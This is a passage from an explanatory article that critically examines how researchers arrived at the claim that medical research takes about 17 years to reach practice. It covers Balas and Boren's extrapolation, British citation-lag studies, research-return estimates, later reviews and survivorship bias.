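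Even if the starting dates were right, any earlier use would shorten the estimate for procedures that later passed 50 percent and lengthen it for those that did not. If 20 percent of women were already having mammograms in 1982, use rose by 50.4 points in 15 years, and the 30 points needed to reach half took 8.9 years rather than the 10.7 in the table. If 10 percent of older people already had the pneumococcal vaccine in 1977, use rose by only 25.6 points in 20 years, and reaching half would take 31.3 years rather than 28.1.

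For several procedures, the trial used as the starting date did not test the procedure itself. The diabetic eye trial tested laser treatment for damaged eyes, which gives doctors a reason to check for damage but little guidance on how often to check. The cholesterol trial tested a drug for men who already had high cholesterol. A doctor in 1985 could accept that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks and still doubt that everyone needed a blood test, so it seems unfair to count that doctor as behind the evidence.

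### Growth in a straight line

The calculation also assumes that use rises by the same number of percentage points every year. New practices more often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt them. Green and colleagues trace research on such patterns to rural sociologists who studied how hybrid seed corn spread among American farmers.

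Drawing a straight line from zero through a single survey result can make a treatment's spread look much slower than it is if the survey is early, or somewhat faster if it is late. For example, if 1 percent of patients receive a treatment at the start and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every two years, the treatment passes half use after about 13 years. A researcher who surveys it in year 8 finds 14 percent use, and a straight line from zero predicts half use in year 29. A researcher who surveys it in year 18 finds 84 percent use, and the same method puts half use in year 11.

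In Balas and Boren's table, five procedures were below 50 percent use when surveyed, with an average of 24.8 years to half use, and four were above it, with an average of 14.4. Part of that gap may be real, because procedures that spread faster get further, but fitting a straight line to an S-curve would produce some of it anyway. The two errors partly offset each other, though there is no reason to expect them to cancel completely. A straight line also has no upper limit, so at the table's rate, cholesterol screening would have reached 118 percent of people by 2004.

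The table gives no observed date at which a procedure reached half use. Five procedures were still below 50 percent after 18, 20, 16, 6 and 5 years, so they are censored cases. The other four had reached 50 percent at some unknown time within 29, 15, 15 and 11 years. These facts are compatible with a true average of 8 years or of 40, so the paper's average depends on the assumption that use grew in a straight line. Alper and colleagues plan to use a better method for incomplete histories, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each case for as long as it was observed and then removes it without counting it as having reached the event. In its usual form, this method still needs dates for the cases that did reach the event, and the table has none. A second survey of each procedure would have helped a good deal.

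### Half of the patients

The choice of 50 percent affects the total more than anything else in the calculation, because when growth follows a straight line, the time needed is proportional to the threshold. If success means reaching a quarter of the patients, the same data give 9 years from submission. A threshold of 80 percent gives 26 years, and reaching everyone gives 32. Balas and Boren ask whether half is enough but don't directly answer. They then cite a 1989 article, *Do Practice Guidelines Guide Practice?*, which concluded that guidelines do not, and say that more needs to be done.

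Green and colleagues omit the threshold when they write that recommended treatments take nine years on average "to be fully implemented". On Balas and Boren's straight line, treatments would reach full use 25 years after the reviews and textbooks.

The right threshold surely differs between procedures. Nearly every older person can have a flu shot, so 50 percent is a modest goal. Some heart attack patients reach the hospital too late for a clot-dissolving drug, and others are too likely to bleed. The table does not include a definition of eligibility, and if its 20 percent is a share of all heart attack patients, 50 percent may be more than good doctors should aim for. Balas and Boren raise this difficulty elsewhere in the article, reporting that only 4 to 13 percent of patients having coronary bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its benefits.

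### How the nine were chosen

Balas and Boren give no rule for choosing the nine procedures. Seven are vaccinations, screening tests or other preventive care, and the other two are drugs for heart attacks. The list includes no surgery, antibiotics or cancer treatments. Preventive care is a poor guide to the rest of medicine because patients usually feel well and so rarely ask for it. A new painkiller, by contrast, has patients who want it and a company that wants to sell it.

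Three of the nine rates come from a 1997 report on the quality of care in American health plans. People who write such reports tend to measure things that they think doctors do too seldom, so a treatment that every hospital adopted within two years is less likely to end up on a list like this one. This selection would also make practice look slower than it is, though nobody can tell by how much from nine cases.

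The quality of the sources varies too. A government health survey supplied the rate for bowel cancer screening, while the rate for foot care came from an article about revised diabetes guidelines in the trade magazine *Drug Topics*. All the rates describe the United States, but the trials come from several countries. The delay for pneumococcal vaccination in older Americans is counted from a trial in the highlands of New Guinea, where pneumonia killed many adults and medical care was very different, so American doctors had some reason to wait for evidence from places more like the United States.

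Balas and Boren were mainly interested in getting doctors to do more of what the evidence already supported, and preventive care was a natural choice for that. In the same article they report a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which prompting doctors, for instance with a computer reminder, raised the use of preventive care by 13.1 percent. If that means percentage points, the increase equals about four years of the average rise in their table.

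## British estimates from guideline citations, and why some also gave 17 years

Grant, Cottrell and colleagues, a British team, also published an estimate of 17 years in 2000, the same year as Balas and Boren's article. In *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines*, they used a different method, starting with finished guidelines and looking back at the papers in the reference lists. Three of the four team members worked for the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, and they hoped to give funders a way to show that research money eventually improves health. Grant had already tried the method on three guidelines in *Evaluating the outcomes of biomedical research on healthcare* (1999).

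### The age of a cited paper

The team took 15 British guidelines on conditions such as asthma, dementia and low back pain. The guidelines' reference lists had 2,501 entries, of which 2,043 were papers in research journals. The team found 1,761 of those papers and worked out how old each was when the guideline citing it came out. The median age was 8 years. A quarter of the papers were more than 10 years old, and 4 percent were more than 25. Grant and colleagues called the median age the knowledge cycle time, a name they adapted from patent research, where analysts measure the median age of the earlier patents that a new patent cites.

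The other nine years came from an attempt to trace the guidelines back to laboratory research, which they rarely cite directly. Only four of the papers they cited had appeared in basic science journals. The team followed citations back through four generations of papers, counting the guidelines' own references as the first. At each step, they took a sample of papers and looked at the papers those cited. They allowed three years between generations, based on an earlier finding that papers take an average of three years to be cited. The three steps added nine years to the 8, for a total of 17.

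This 17-year period ends when a guideline is published, whereas Balas and Boren's ends when half of the patients receive the treatment. Its length also depends on how many generations of citations the team traced. Three would have given 14 years and five would have given 20. Only 8 percent of the papers in the fourth generation came from basic research journals, compared with 25 percent of all British biomedical papers, so that generation does not mark the point where laboratory research begins.

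### Five advances in newborn care

Three years later, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) also arrived at 17 years in *From Bedside to Bench*. They had set out to repeat a well-known 1976 study by Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, who identified the key articles behind major advances in heart and lung medicine and classed 62 percent of them as basic research. Grant's team decided that nobody could repeat the study from its published description, so they traced citations instead.

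In a survey, experts identified five advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. For each advance, the team searched for papers from 1995 to 1999, which it called generation 1. The most cited 5 percent of the references in those papers became generation 2, and the team selected generations 3 and 4 the same way.

| Advance | Median year, generation 1 | Median year, generation 4 | Years between |
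|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 1997 | 1980 | 17 |
| Replacement surfactant (keeps a premature baby's lungs from collapsing) | 1996 | 1983 | 13 |
| Antenatal steroids (help the lungs mature before a premature birth) | 1997 | 1980 | 17 |
| Parenteral nutrition (feeding through a vein) | 1997 | 1976 | 21 |
| Ultrasound | 1997 | 1980 | 17 |

Three of the five figures are 17 years, and the mean of all five is also 17. The abstract of the journal version, *Basic research and health* (2003), gives a lag of "about 17 years". Grant and colleagues thought this lag was "nearly identical" to the result from the guidelines.

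The two results conflict, although both total 17 years. They match only because the guideline study includes the gap between generation 1 and the guideline, and the newborn study leaves it out. The newborn study's 17 years cover the three steps from generation 4 to generation 1, or about 5.7 years a step. The guideline study allowed 9 years for the same three steps and 8 for the gap. With steps of 5.7 years, its estimate would have been 25 years. The choice of papers may explain some of the difference in step length, since the newborn study kept only the most cited references, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

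The newborn study also doesn't trace research to a guideline or to patient care. It measures how far back the chain of references from recent research papers goes, which may have little to do with when hospitals adopted a treatment. The report's own history of antenatal steroids shows this. In 1969, Liggins described premature lambs that had well-aerated lungs after steroids had set off labor in the ewes. The first human trial followed in 1972, and the report dates widespread use to 1999, 30 years after the lamb study. In the citation tracing, the oldest generation of steroid papers has a median year of 1980, eight years after the human trial. For surfactant, the median is 1983, three years after the paper that the report gives as the human trial.

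The search terms also brought in some unrelated papers. An expert checked 280 of the generation 1 papers on steroids and judged 56 of them irrelevant or too distant from the subject.

### What the wait does to the value of research

In 2008, Brunel University's Health Economics Research Group, the Office of Health Economics and the research institute RAND Europe published *Medical Research: What's it Worth?*, an economic study of what Britain had gained from public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research. To match each year's health gains with the earlier spending that had helped produce them, they needed to estimate the lag between the two. Their best estimate was 17 years.

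They expressed the answer as an internal rate of return. This is the yearly interest rate a savings account would have to pay for the money spent on research to grow into the value of the benefits by the time they arrived. Suppose £1 million of research leads to a single health gain worth £4 million. If the gain comes after 10 years, the return is about 15 percent a year. The same gain gives a return of 8.5 percent if it comes after 17 years and 5.7 percent if it comes after 25.

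The real calculation followed this pattern. According to Morris and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2008 report, the health gains from cardiovascular research gave a return of 9 percent a year with a lag of 17 years. A lag of 10 years raised the return to 13 percent and a lag of 25 years lowered it to 6 percent. (The report's better-known total of 39 percent includes another 30 percent for benefits to the wider economy.)

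All three rates are above the British government's minimum of 3.5 percent for investments, so the lag affected the size of the return but not the case that the research had been worth paying for. The British groups had some evidence for part of their lag, while other economists had simply picked a number. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* reports that in 2003 the Australian consultancy Access Economics compared spending with health gains in the same year, which assumes no lag, and that in 2008 it assumed a lag of 40 years.

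### How much of each total is measured

The 2014 cancer study used the same approach as the 2008 report. So did *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018), which covers conditions such as arthritis, osteoporosis and back pain. In each case, the researchers measured the ages of the papers cited in British guidelines, then added an allowance for the time from the award of funding to publication and the time from recommendation to use, which the guidelines do not record.

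| Research | Mean age of cited papers | Allowance | Total lag | Yearly return from health gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease (2008) | about 10 years | about 7 years | 17 years | 9% |
| Cancer (2014) | 8 years | 7 years | 15 years | 10% |
| Musculoskeletal disease (2018) | 9 years | 7 years | 16 years | 7% |

The split for cardiovascular disease is a reconstruction from two accounts. Morris and colleagues list 13 years from publication to guideline for the cardiovascular study and mention an assumed three-year lag for publication. According to the cancer study, its allowance of about 7 years was reached in the same way as the 2008 report's. The two accounts are consistent if the 13 years already include the three-year lag. That would leave about 10 years for the age of the papers and 4 for the time from guideline to use.

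Between 41 and 47 percent of each total is an assumed allowance. Because the allowance is the same for all three fields, the totals can differ only in the ages of the cited papers. The similar totals of 15, 16 and 17 years are therefore weaker evidence of a regular lag than they appear. If doctors took up new arthritis treatments in two years and new cancer treatments in ten, the method would not detect the difference.

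Four years from guideline to use is also less than half of the 9.3 years in Balas and Boren's diagram. Using 9.3 years in the cancer study would raise its total lag from 15 years to about 20, and at 20 years its return falls from 10.1 to 7.4 percent. At 10 years the return is 14.6 percent. The 10- and 20-year lags were arbitrary values, used to show how much the lag affected the return.

The total also depends on the choice of average. The guideline study of 2000 used a median, while the cancer study used a mean. If the cancer study had used its median of 6 years, its total would have been 13 years.

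Falling smoking rates matter more to the cancer calculation than any of this. They supplied 65 percent of the net benefit, and without them the return drops to 2.4 percent, below the government's minimum. The authors call it unrealistic to leave them out. But researchers studied musculoskeletal disease next partly because smoking has little effect on it, and the 7 percent return they found there is better evidence that the result does not depend on smoking.

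Neither end of the lag has a single date, according to the cancer study. Research spending often starts with small pilot studies and ends with large trials, so much of the money may be spent late. A lag measured from when the money was spent can therefore be much shorter than one measured from when the idea arose, and it probably should be shorter when used to calculate a financial return.

### Why the age of a paper is not a delay

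Knowledge cycle time, the measured part of these totals, is the age of the evidence in a guideline. Readers can easily mistake it for the time the evidence took to reach the guideline.

Suppose a trial is published in 1990, and a guideline panel cites it when recommending the treatment in 1992 and again in revisions in 1997, 2002 and 2007. The wait was 2 years, but the trial's age at each citation is 2, 7, 12 and 17 years. Someone who collects all four guidelines will record a mean age of 9.5 years, while someone who has only the last will record 17. Panels will go on citing better trials for longer, which will make the uptake of those trials seem slower.

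Cancer guidelines suggest that the difference is large. Papers cited in the British guidelines had a mean age of 8 years, while Borchert's team found average waits of 1.7 and 3 years between the publication of trial results and a new recommendation in Germany. Re-citation can't account for the whole gap, because the countries and periods differ and Borchert's team looked only at treatments that panels had recently accepted. It still seems unlikely that British panels were simply five or six years slower.

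Other features of reference lists make evidence look younger. A panel that relies on a systematic review may cite the review but none of its trials, so a review from last year can stand in for trials from the 1980s. The number of medical papers published also grows each year, which gives any panel more recent papers to cite than old ones. Many references have nothing to do with a treatment's effects and may instead describe how common a disease is, what it costs, or why the panel decided against a drug.

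Soon after the guideline study appeared, Iain Chalmers responded in a letter to the BMJ, *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research* (Chalmers, 2000). He welcomed the study as an improvement on ordinary citation counts but thought the team might have "attempted to bridge too great a distance" between journal papers and guidelines.

The largest omission is the research that no guideline cites. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that they had examined only the "successful" papers and did not know how many relevant ones the panels had passed over. Some of those papers deserved to be passed over, but others were good studies that panels had not yet taken up, which are censored cases in statistical terms. If panels in a field took up a tenth of the good trials immediately and ignored the rest, the field would have a very short knowledge cycle time even though most of its good trials went unused.

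Re-citation raises the estimate, while newer reviews and missing papers lower it. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear whether 8 years overestimates or underestimates the wait.

### Following trials forward

In 2000 Grant's team suggested starting instead with a body of research published some time ago and following what happened to it. Alper's 2026 plan does this for trials of anemia drugs in kidney patients. For each of the 159 trial reports, the investigators will use the citation database Scopus to list every article that cites it, and will read those articles starting with the oldest. They will look for an article that selected its evidence systematically, used the trial in its results and made a recommendation. If they find a systematic review that makes no recommendation, they will follow the articles that cite the review. The search for each trial will stop at the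 first recommendation.

This removes two of the older method's faults. Each trial has one lag, however many later guidelines cite it, so the hypothetical trial from 1990 would have a lag of 2 years. The search also passes through reviews, so if a trial reached a guideline through a review, its lag still starts from the trial's own date. Alper and colleagues will combine multiple reports of the same trial into one case so that the trial isn't counted more than once.

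They also plan to compare trials from before 2000, from 2000 to 2011, from 2012 to 2019 and from after 2019, to see whether the pace has changed. The sample is badly suited to this because every report in it has already reached a guideline. A trial published in 2020 can have taken six years at most to get there, while one published in 1995 could have taken thirty. Recent trials would therefore appear to reach guidelines faster even if panels had not sped up. A fair comparison would need a list of trials that the investigators drew up without knowing which had reached a guideline.

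The article, published in April 2026, is a protocol and has no results yet. The results will cover one group of drugs for one condition, and only the time up to a recommendation. They could replace the 8 years in the British totals, at least for that condition, but not the 7 years. They could not confirm or refute Balas and Boren's 17 years, because that figure depends on how many patients receive a treatment.

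### Whether the seventeens support each other

By 2011 several sources gave 17 years, and Morris and colleagues asked whether this was a coincidence. One of their examples was Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry, *Strategic Orientation and Alliance Portfolio Configuration*. By their account, the book used figures from an earlier source to put the time from a drug's discovery to its sale at 10 to 17 years, with 12 as the middle figure.

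| Source | Start | End | Where the 17 comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Submission of a manuscript | Half of eligible patients treated | Average speed of nine procedures, extended in a straight line |
| Guideline study (2000) | Publication of a fourth-generation paper | Publication of a guideline | Median age of 8 years plus three assumed steps of 3 |
| Newborn study (2003) | Publication of a fourth-generation paper | Research papers of 1995–1999 | Three of five results, which ran from 13 to 21 |
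| *What's it Worth?* (2008) | Spending on research | Health gain | Age of cited papers plus an allowance |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug | Top of a range |

These estimates don't support each other, because they measure different things, and some of them hardly overlap. Balas and Boren start counting at publication, and a drug usually goes on sale at about the time its main trials are published. If a drug took 17 years to reach the market and another 17 to reach half of the patients, the two periods would add up to more than 30 years.

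The sources are not independent of one another either. Jonathan Grant led the guideline and newborn studies and was an author of both the 2008 report and the 2011 review that reported the agreement. Morris and colleagues also mention that the 2008 estimate took "other studies" into account, including some that their review covers. Their review covers Balas and Boren's article and both of Grant's earlier studies, so an earlier estimate of 17 years may have influenced the 2008 one.

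Some agreement is also likely by chance. The 2011 review gathered 23 papers, many reporting several lags, so a few of those lags were bound to match. People who notice the match tend to leave out the lags of 13 and 21 years from newborn care and Wratschko's 12. The cardiovascular and cancer studies also both attribute 17 percent of the health gains to British research, but that shared figure is not evidence for a 17-year lag.

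Morris and colleagues offered another possible explanation, which is that citation indexes, other records and people's memories all get worse further back in time. Investigators may therefore miss the longest lags, and their averages may cluster below a ceiling. This could well shorten some estimates, but it does not explain why they would cluster at 17 years. The review's own table includes a mean of 28 years from the enabling research to the sale of a drug, so investigators can trace longer lags. Balas and Boren extrapolated from recent rates of use and did not trace old records.

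The decision to stop after four generations of citations mostly set the upper limit on the time span in Grant's two studies. The 2003 report acknowledges that going back further would have lengthened the span. At the pace it reports, a fifth generation would have raised the average for newborn care to nearly 23 years.

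## What reviewers found when they compared the studies

In 2011 Morris and colleagues tried to place all the published lags on one timeline from research to patients, so that funders could see how long each stage took. They concluded that the existing studies did not allow this, because few had measured the same thing and only one had followed research as far as its use in practice.

### The 2011 review

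They first merged earlier descriptions of the route into one simple model. Then they searched Google Scholar, Web of Science, PubMed and EBSCO for terms such as "time lag", "delays" and "valley of death" (a common name for the gap between laboratory findings and usable products). The searches found few relevant papers, so they also followed citations backward and forward and looked through likely journals. They kept the 23 papers that gave a figure for a lag in developing a health intervention. For each lag they recorded the start, the end, the average and the range, where the paper gave them. They acknowledge that they may have missed some studies.

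Six of the papers in Morris and colleagues' table measure the time to publication of an article, seven to the approval or sale of a product, and three to a guideline. Only Balas and Boren's measures the time to use in practice, so Morris and colleagues had no second measurement to check the 17 years against.

These are some of the lags they found, in rough order of length:

| Subject | Start | End | Years |
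|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer trials at two centers (2010) | Application to run the trial | Enrollment | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Cancer drugs (2010) | Conference abstract | Full paper | 0.4 to 1.6, mean 0.75 |
| AIDS trials (1998) | Registration of the trial | Publication | Median 5.5, middle half 3.9 to 7 |
| US drugs (2003) | Start of clinical testing | Marketing approval | 7.5 |
| British guidelines (2000) | Publication of a cited paper | Guideline | 0 to 49, median 8 |
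| Heart attack treatments (1992) | Publication of trials | Expert recommendation | 6 to 13 |
| Drugs (2010) | Chemical synthesis | US approval | 11.5 |
| Balas and Boren (2000) | "Original research" | Use in practice | 17 |
| Highly cited treatments (2008) | First description | Highly cited paper | Median 24, middle half 14 to 44 |
| Drugs (1996) | Enabling scientific research | Sale | 11 to 67, mean 28 |

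The times reported by different studies can't be added together to get a total. Morris and colleagues point out that some studies report a longer wait between publication and a guideline than others report for developing a drug and bringing it to market. Both figures may be right, because the studies covered different treatments in different decades.

Adding the median times for each step can give the wrong total, even when they all come from one study. In the AIDS trials, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 years from completion to submission and 0.8 years from submission to publication. Those medians add up to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years.

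The 28-year average comes from a 1996 paper by the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, who used narrative histories of drug discoveries and dated each drug from the research that made it possible. The times ranged from 11 to 67 years, so the mean is a poor guide to any one drug. Choosing the enabling research also takes judgment. In a related working paper, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (2000), Cockburn and Henderson studied the histories of 21 significant drugs and found that public and private research often influenced each other, which leaves such histories with no obvious first event.

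The longest lag in the 2011 table is 306 years, for the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It comes from Comroe and Dripps, whose 1976 study Grant's team later tried to repeat. A lag that long mostly depends on how far back researchers choose to trace the earlier work.

Morris and colleagues also criticized how researchers reported their results. Few papers gave a range, and one review reported medians where the original study had reported means. They cite another review in which trials with negative or null results took "just over a year longer" on average to appear than positive ones. The negative trials took six to eight years and the positive ones four to five, so a slow negative trial could take four years longer to appear than a fast positive one. Their own article has slips too. Its text reverses two publication delays at the Spanish journal Medicina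 Clínica, attributing the longer one to 1992 instead of 1982.

The reviewers asked researchers and funders to agree on definitions and to study the whole distribution of lags, to find out what the fastest and slowest cases had in common. They also wanted to know which lags are worthwhile, since some of the time is spent making sure a treatment is safe and works. These requests are sensible, but meeting them would take a good deal of new data.

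### Tracing famous treatments back

The median of 24 years in the table comes from *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, a 2008 article in the journal *Science* by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and two others. The cancer surgeon David Gorski quotes its main results at length in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

The team found 32 treatments that were claimed to be effective in at least one study published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they searched for the earliest article on preparing, isolating or synthesizing it, or the earliest patent if that came first. They measured the lag from that date to the earliest highly cited study. The median lag was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags fell between 14 and 44 years.

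The lag differed most according to whether later research supported the original claims. The median was 44 years for treatments whose famous claims were later contradicted or whose benefits proved smaller than first reported. For the rest it was 16.5 years, which also rounds to 17. The slower group included vitamin E, flavonoids (compounds found in many plants) and estrogens. All had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large gains in survival from them.

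The 24-year figure therefore includes time that was not a delay in helping patients. Decades passed between the isolation of vitamin E and the claim that it prevents heart disease, but that benefit turned out not to exist. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues concluded from this group that claims of large benefits from old treatments deserve extra caution. The 16.5-year figure is the better measure of how long useful treatments take.

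These figures depend on the starting point. The team also counted from the first description of any substance in the same class, meaning one with similar characteristics that worked in a similar way. This raised the median to 27 years overall and to 22 years for treatments that held up.

The end point, 1,000 citations, does not measure use either. A paper can be cited that often because doctors have adopted the treatment, because researchers are arguing about it, or because the disease is common and many people write about it. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on the article, raises the last of these problems. It notes that the list left out bone marrow transplants, antibodies for treating cancer and all genetic tests, which are some of the best-known successes of the period.

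According to the same post, the team also concluded that treatments advance faster when laboratory and clinical researchers work together. That may well be true, but it seems hard to establish from 32 famous treatments without comparing them with treatments that stalled.

Morris and colleagues also took a number from this study that can't be right as they describe it. They give 221 years as the upper end of the middle half of cases for the time from a treatment's first description to its first specific use. But the upper end for the longer interval, from first description to the highly cited paper, is only 44 years, and the first report of a use can't come after the highly cited paper about that use. The 221 is probably a misprint or the longest single case.

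### Seven histories with dated markers

In 2015 Hanney and colleagues tried to supply the kind of common measure the 2011 review had asked for. They reconstructed the histories of seven interventions in heart disease and mental health, using their list of 11 datable events. The dates came from interviews, archives, publications and, for the two drugs, court cases over patents. For example, the published source for the animal tests of the antipsychotic olanzapine was a later patent dispute.

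The researchers laid out each history on parallel tracks for discovery, human research, reviews, policy and practice. To make the totals comparable, they measured the time from when someone had defined the intervention and chosen it for testing until a concerted national effort to introduce it began in Britain.

| Intervention | Discovery to human research | Human research to first review | Review to first policy statement | Policy to national introduction | Total years |
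|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (a blood pressure drug) | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Bans on smoking, from evidence on passive smoking | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
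| Early treatment services for schizophrenia | 6 | 7, directly to policy | none before policy | 5 | 18 |

The second column of years combines several phases for the drugs and for screening. Hanney and colleagues call some of the dates estimates. For smoking, they also counted from the first evidence that it causes ill health, which gave 26 or 54 years depending on the advertising ban.

The drugs moved fairly quickly, especially once human trials had begun, and Hanney and colleagues attribute this to commercial pressure. When olanzapine's phase III trials succeeded, its manufacturer had a strong reason to seek approval worldwide and planned accordingly. Cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking therapy, had no comparable commercial pressure behind it. Doctors can also prescribe a new drug soon after reading about it, but the therapy needed trained therapists. The National Health Service didn't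 have enough of them, and training more may take years.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of starting point. A drug has a fairly clear beginning, when a chemist first makes it for the condition in question. It is much harder to decide when someone "defined" a talking therapy, and choosing an earlier date adds years to the total. The choice matters for drugs too. Olanzapine's full history, from early research to a recommendation by the national guideline body NICE, covers 28 years rather than 20.

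The policy column is also hard to interpret because NICE was set up in 1999, and some of the apparent wait for a recommendation came before then. British guidelines first listed amlodipine as a third choice, so its zero does not mean that doctors everywhere switched to it at once. It became a first choice only after a later trial, which the investigators stopped early because more patients were dying on the comparison treatment. They published quickly, and NICE brought forward its revision of the guideline.

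### What overlapping stages do to a sum

Hanney and colleagues measured each stage from its start to the start of the next one, so they counted the first community study of aneurysm screening as 5 years rather than 7. Adding the full 7 years would count 1989 to 1991 twice and raise the total from 26 years to 28.

Gaps cause the opposite error. If a trial reports in 1990 and nobody begins a review until 1996, adding the lengths of the trial and the review leaves out the six years between them. Measuring from the start of one stage to the start of the next includes the gap, so the intervals always add up to the total time. However, this method doesn't show how long any stage took to finish, and work on the earlier track may continue for years, as it did with amlodipine.

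Adding up stages taken from separate studies, as Balas and Boren's diagram does, requires assuming that each stage begins exactly when the last one ends. The published dates often don't show whether that happened. The paper on olanzapine's phase II trial appeared only after phase III had started, so someone working from publication dates alone could put the two in the wrong order or calculate a negative interval between them.

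Many of the years in these histories were well spent. Screening finds some aneurysms that would never have burst, and the men who have them may have dangerous surgery they didn't need. The long trial was needed to show whether screening did more good than harm. Hanney and colleagues therefore suggest calling the total "elapsed time" and keeping "time lag" for delays that should be removed. They found more such delays in the discovery stage than in other stages, but do not generalize from seven cases.

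Accepting less evidence can also shorten the process. The reviewers cite a study in which HIV drugs had the shortest development times, because the US regulator accepted applications for almost all of them without large completed trials. That was probably a good trade for a fatal disease with few treatments, but it would be a worse one for a drug that healthy people take for decades to lower a small risk.

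### Hong Kong's lags by discipline

A much larger set of cases comes from Hong Kong, where the government's 2020 assessment of university research asked for examples of research that had benefited society. According to Phipps, in *17 years from research to impact*, the firm Vertigo Ventures analyzed 264 case studies that expert panels had given one of the top two ratings. It measured the time from the underlying research to the benefit, and reported an average for each discipline:

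| Discipline | Average lag in years |
|---|---|
| Planning and surveying | 7 |
| Visual arts | 7.3 |
| Communications and media | 7.6 |
| Chinese medicine | 11 |
| Clinical medicine | 12.2 |
| Nursing and related fields | 13.9 |
| Biological sciences | 15.4 |
| Philosophy | 16.5 |
| Clinical dentistry | 19 |

Phipps puts the average for health research at 14 years, "close but not quite 17". This average gives the four health disciplines equal weight, so dentistry counts as much as all of clinical medicine. Without dentistry, which averaged 19 years, the figure is 12.4. The 264 case studies covered 41 disciplines, or about six per discipline, so a few old projects could account for dentistry's longer average.

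The disciplines also differ in what counts as a benefit. Wonkhe's *The impact of Hong Kong university research on society* describes examples that universities entered, including a drone manufacturer, better air conditioning and a televised lecture series with 20 million viewers. A lecture can reach its audience on the day of broadcast. None of these benefits resembles half of eligible patients receiving a treatment, and a clinical case study could qualify with a much smaller change.

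The assessment also limited how long a lag could be. Vertigo Ventures describes its averages as applying "within the allowable time window", so they exclude research that took longer. The averages also cover only successful cases. Universities chose 345 to enter, and Vertigo Ventures averaged only the 264 with high ratings. Library Learning Space (2022) announced the results as a general finding that research takes 7 to 19 years to have an impact on society. That is the range of the discipline averages for successful projects, and individual projects surely varied more.

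### Reviews since 2024

Newer reviews have added arguments but few new measurements of the lag. In their 2026 plan, Alper and colleagues list the 17-year estimate and four other ranges, all of which were already in the 2011 table. They write that nobody knows whether any of these estimates still hold now that doctors use the internet. Borchert and colleagues made the most useful new measurement, but it covers only 22 cancer treatments and follows them only as far as the guideline.

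Thomson and colleagues note that until recently there was little research on how fast a health system should adopt new practices. Fast adoption makes most sense when a treatment is low in risk and has strong evidence behind it. They warn against adopting treatments too early, pointing to the use of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, against COVID-19 before there was good evidence that it worked.

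### Looking back from successes

Nearly all of these studies look back at how long successes took, which leaves out the failures. Counting only successes also makes recent cases look fast, as in the sample Alper and colleagues chose, because the slower ones have not yet had time to succeed.

Suppose researchers publish ten good trials in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2005. In every group, one treatment reaches practice after 5 years, one after 10, one after 20 and one after 30. The other six never do. In 2010 someone collects all the successes and looks back:

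| Year of the trials | Lags of the successes by 2010 | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5, 10, 20, 30 | 16.3 |
| 1990 | 5, 10, 20 | 11.7 |
| 2000 | 5, 10 | 7.5 |
| 2005 | 5 | 5 |

Adoption appears to have become three times faster, though its actual speed has not changed. The ten successes took an average of 12 years, but the true average for treatments that eventually succeed is 16.3 years. The 24 treatments that will never reach anyone are not counted.

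Starting with the full list of 40 trials would avoid both mistakes. In every group, one treatment in ten reached practice within 5 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, applied to the same 40 trials in 2010, gives the correct shares for longer periods as well: 20 percent within 10 years, 30 percent within 20 and 40 percent within 30. It also shows that the lag has no median, because fewer than half of the treatments ever reach practice.

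Selection bias affects some studies more than others. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues chose papers by when they became highly cited and set no limit on how old a treatment could be, so their sample could include very slow cases. It still left out treatments that failed and treatments that worked but attracted fewer citations.

Some researchers have started with discoveries and followed them forward. The 2008 *Science* article cites earlier work on 101 discoveries that major basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983 with claims of clear clinical promise. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment and only one was in extensive use. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* reports the same result and adds that discoveries with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to have one. A study limited to the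 five licensed treatments could have reported a reasonable average lag while leaving out the other 96 discoveries. Not all of the 96 were losses to patients, because many promising laboratory findings turn out to be wrong or unusable.

That study also found that discoveries reached human testing about eight times faster when an author worked in industry, with a plausible range of 3 to 19 times. Companies may have sped up the work, but they may also have joined projects that already looked closest to a product.

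The 2011 table includes another study that followed projects forward. It began with projects that an Australian hospital's ethics committee had approved between 1979 and 1981, and checked in 1992 which ones had led to a publication. The table gives a lag of 3.9 to 5.7 years for projects with positive results and 6.9 years to infinity for those with negative or inconclusive results. The upper limit is infinity because the investigators had still not published some of these projects, which a study that began with published papers would have missed.

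Balas and Boren's calculation avoids part of the bias because five of its nine procedures had not yet reached half of the patients. A study of completed cases would have left those five out. But Balas and Boren needed a rate of use for each procedure, so they could include only procedures whose use someone had surveyed. A treatment that did well in a trial and then disappeared was unlikely to appear in their table.

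## How fast clinical practice has changed in measured cases

Balas and Boren had to estimate when their nine procedures would reach half of the patients, but researchers with longer runs of data can find the year in the data itself. In the cases they have measured, practice took from a few weeks to more than 20 years to change.

### Five ways to prevent or detect cancer

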